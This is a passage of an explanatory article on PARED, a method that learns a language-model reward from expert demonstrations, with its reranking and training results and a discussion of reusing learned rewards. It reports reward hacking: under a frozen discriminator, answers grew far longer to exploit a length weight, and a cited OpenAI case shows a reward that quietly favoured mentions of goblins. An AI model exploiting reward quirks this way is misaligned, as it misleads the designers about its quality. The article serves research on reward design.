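To keep the reward stable, PARED gives half the weight to data from before training and half to the model's latest answers. In the example above, if the model always made a suggestion, the discriminator's weighted data would contain suggestions 60% of the time, halfway between the 20% from before training and the current 100%. The reward would then be −0.56 with a suggestion and −1.10 without, so this version of the loop can push a model to make suggestions more often than the expert does.

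### Gains from reranking and training

Wiliński and colleagues first tested reranking with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They had it write 16 answers to each prompt and compared the answer with the highest reward to another picked at random. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. Excluding ties, the highest-reward answer won 58.2% of the time, with 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults. The uncertainty interval for adults included 50%.

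This gain is small, although the discriminator recognised the expert well. Given one answer from each source, it would score the expert's higher 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But in reranking it had to choose among answers from the same model, and these were often similar. The discriminator may also have learned GPT-5.1's general style, since the figure fell to 68% when both sets of answers came from GPT-5.1, one with the expert's instructions and one without.

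The researchers then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, with 4,000 demonstrations. One baseline, called direct reward here, simply maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its own original version, leaving out ties:

| Method | Starting point | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Original model | 79.0% | 50.1% |
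| DPO | Original model | 46.9% | 47.1% |
| Direct reward | Original model | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| PARED | Original model | 72.1% | 51.7% |
| DPO | Fine-tuned model | 82.0% | 54.2% |
| Direct reward | Fine-tuned model | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| PARED | Fine-tuned model | 85.8% | 61.8% |

Qwen did best when it was first fine-tuned on the demonstrations and then trained on the PARED reward. The direct reward made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations supplied useful information about how to weigh the features. But for Gemma, the direct reward clearly beat PARED from both starting points, and PARED's improvement over fine-tuning came mainly from answers for children. DPO was at a disadvantage with Gemma because the rejected answers it learned from came from Qwen.

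With 500 demonstrations, PARED reached about 65% from either starting point, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning alone. On another set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen did better when PARED started from the original model (71.7%) than when it started from the fine-tuned one (66.6%).

The best model may not have improved by becoming more like the expert. When PARED started from the original Qwen, the distance between the model's features and the expert's fell by about 69%. When it started from the fine-tuned Qwen, which began much closer to the expert, the distance roughly tripled, even though the judge preferred the result. The judge's preference for certain styles may explain part of the gain. The reported intervals also don't cover variation between training runs.

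### A fixed reward that favoured long answers

Wiliński and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned Qwen with the discriminator frozen. The model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the expert's averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers above the expert's in about 92% of comparisons. The model's win rate against the original model was 58.1%, compared with 85.8% when the discriminator kept learning.

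The cause was visible in the discriminator's weights. The program measures length as tokens divided by 2,048, so the average answer's length rose from 0.28 to 0.72. For adults, the weights were 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Together they add

2.57 × (0.72 − 0.28) + 2.75 × (0.72² − 0.28²) = 2.3

to the weighted sum, which makes the odds that the expert wrote the answer about ten times higher. (This leaves out the products of length with other features.)

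Updating the discriminator kept the average length at about 650 tokens. Removing length from the features also removed this incentive, and the frozen and updated versions then performed about equally well. The updates therefore mattered most when the reward contained something the model could exploit.

Inspecting the reward helps here because a designer can see the weight on length and ask whether longer answers are really better. A reward model that takes the whole text as input has no such list of weights. But PARED's reward is only partly readable, because its five topics come from word statistics and have no names, and its helpfulness score comes from a language model whose own preferences are hidden.

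OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how such a preference can go unnoticed. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" style also gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The habit spread to answers in other styles and grew over several releases before OpenAI found the cause. PARED has no weight for goblins, but if the model that scores helpfulness gave higher scores to answers with goblins, PARED would pass that preference on, and its weights would show only that helpfulness counts.

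### Discriminators that read the whole answer

The features also limit what PARED can learn, as they did with the driver who avoided schools. Two answers with the same eight feature values get the same reward, even if one invents a source and the other cites a real one.

Other methods let a language model read the answers directly. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) train a critic to tell an expert's answer from the model's, while the model learns to write answers that the critic can't distinguish from the expert's. Both the critic and the model reason in words before they respond, and no program checks the answers. Such a critic could notice an invented source, but it could also use any other difference between the two answers, such as a favourite phrase. Wiliński and colleagues describe a related system by Damani and colleagues, in which discriminators that read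 whole stories exploited the stories' length and made training unstable, and summarised features worked better.

Some methods that learn from demonstrations also require a way to tell which answers are correct. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the model's own answers to the discriminator's good examples if they reach the expert's result, and to its bad examples if they don't. This avoids penalising a correct solution just because the expert didn't write it, but it works only where somebody can define a matching result. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) points out that TextGAIL, an earlier adversarial method, would require the expert's reasoning as well as the answers if applied to current reasoning models.

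### What the designer still decides

PARED removes the need to set the weights by hand, but the designer still has to define a good answer. In the main experiment, that definition came from the instructions given to GPT-5.1 on how to answer adults and children, and from the prompts another model used to score helpfulness and harmlessness. None of the demonstrations came from people, despite the paper's title. If GPT-5.1 was too cautious with children, the inferred reward would encourage the same caution.

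The learning procedure matters too, since freezing the discriminator produced a much worse model from the same features and demonstrations. The method also assumes that the expert's answers are the ones to aim for. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, which the demonstrations can't confirm.

### Can a learned reward be reused?

One advantage of an explicit reward is that a designer could correct and reuse it. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that current methods waste safety work by tying it to one model. DPO, for example, trains people's preferences directly into the model's weights, so a designer who wants to change them or apply them to a new model has to train again. Malomgré and Simoens propose learning a reward from expert data without involving the policy. People and programs would then search this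 reward for mistakes, patch them, and check that each patch hadn't caused new ones.

The proposal has had little testing. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas. It illustrates the process in a three-dimensional toy world, where the learned reward gave one region the wrong value and a correction fixed it. Malomgré and Simoens suggest using the reward for potential-based shaping, or as a penalty where the existing policy is unsafe and has to change.

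In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use language models to write reward code that explains a set of demonstrations. A designer can read and edit this code directly. They report that it produced strong policies for simulated robots, a simple grid world and tasks on Android phones, though these tasks have clearer goals than a helpful conversation.

PARED's results show why learned rewards may be difficult to reuse for language models. A frozen reward led the model to write ever longer answers, but a reward that keeps adapting becomes less informative as the model improves. In the example with safer suggestions, both kinds of answer earn −0.69 once the model matches the expert, so a new model would learn nothing from that final reward. Wiliński and colleagues fitted separate rewards for reranking and for each training run, and the five topics can differ from run to run. They haven't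 tested whether a reward learned with one model can train another.
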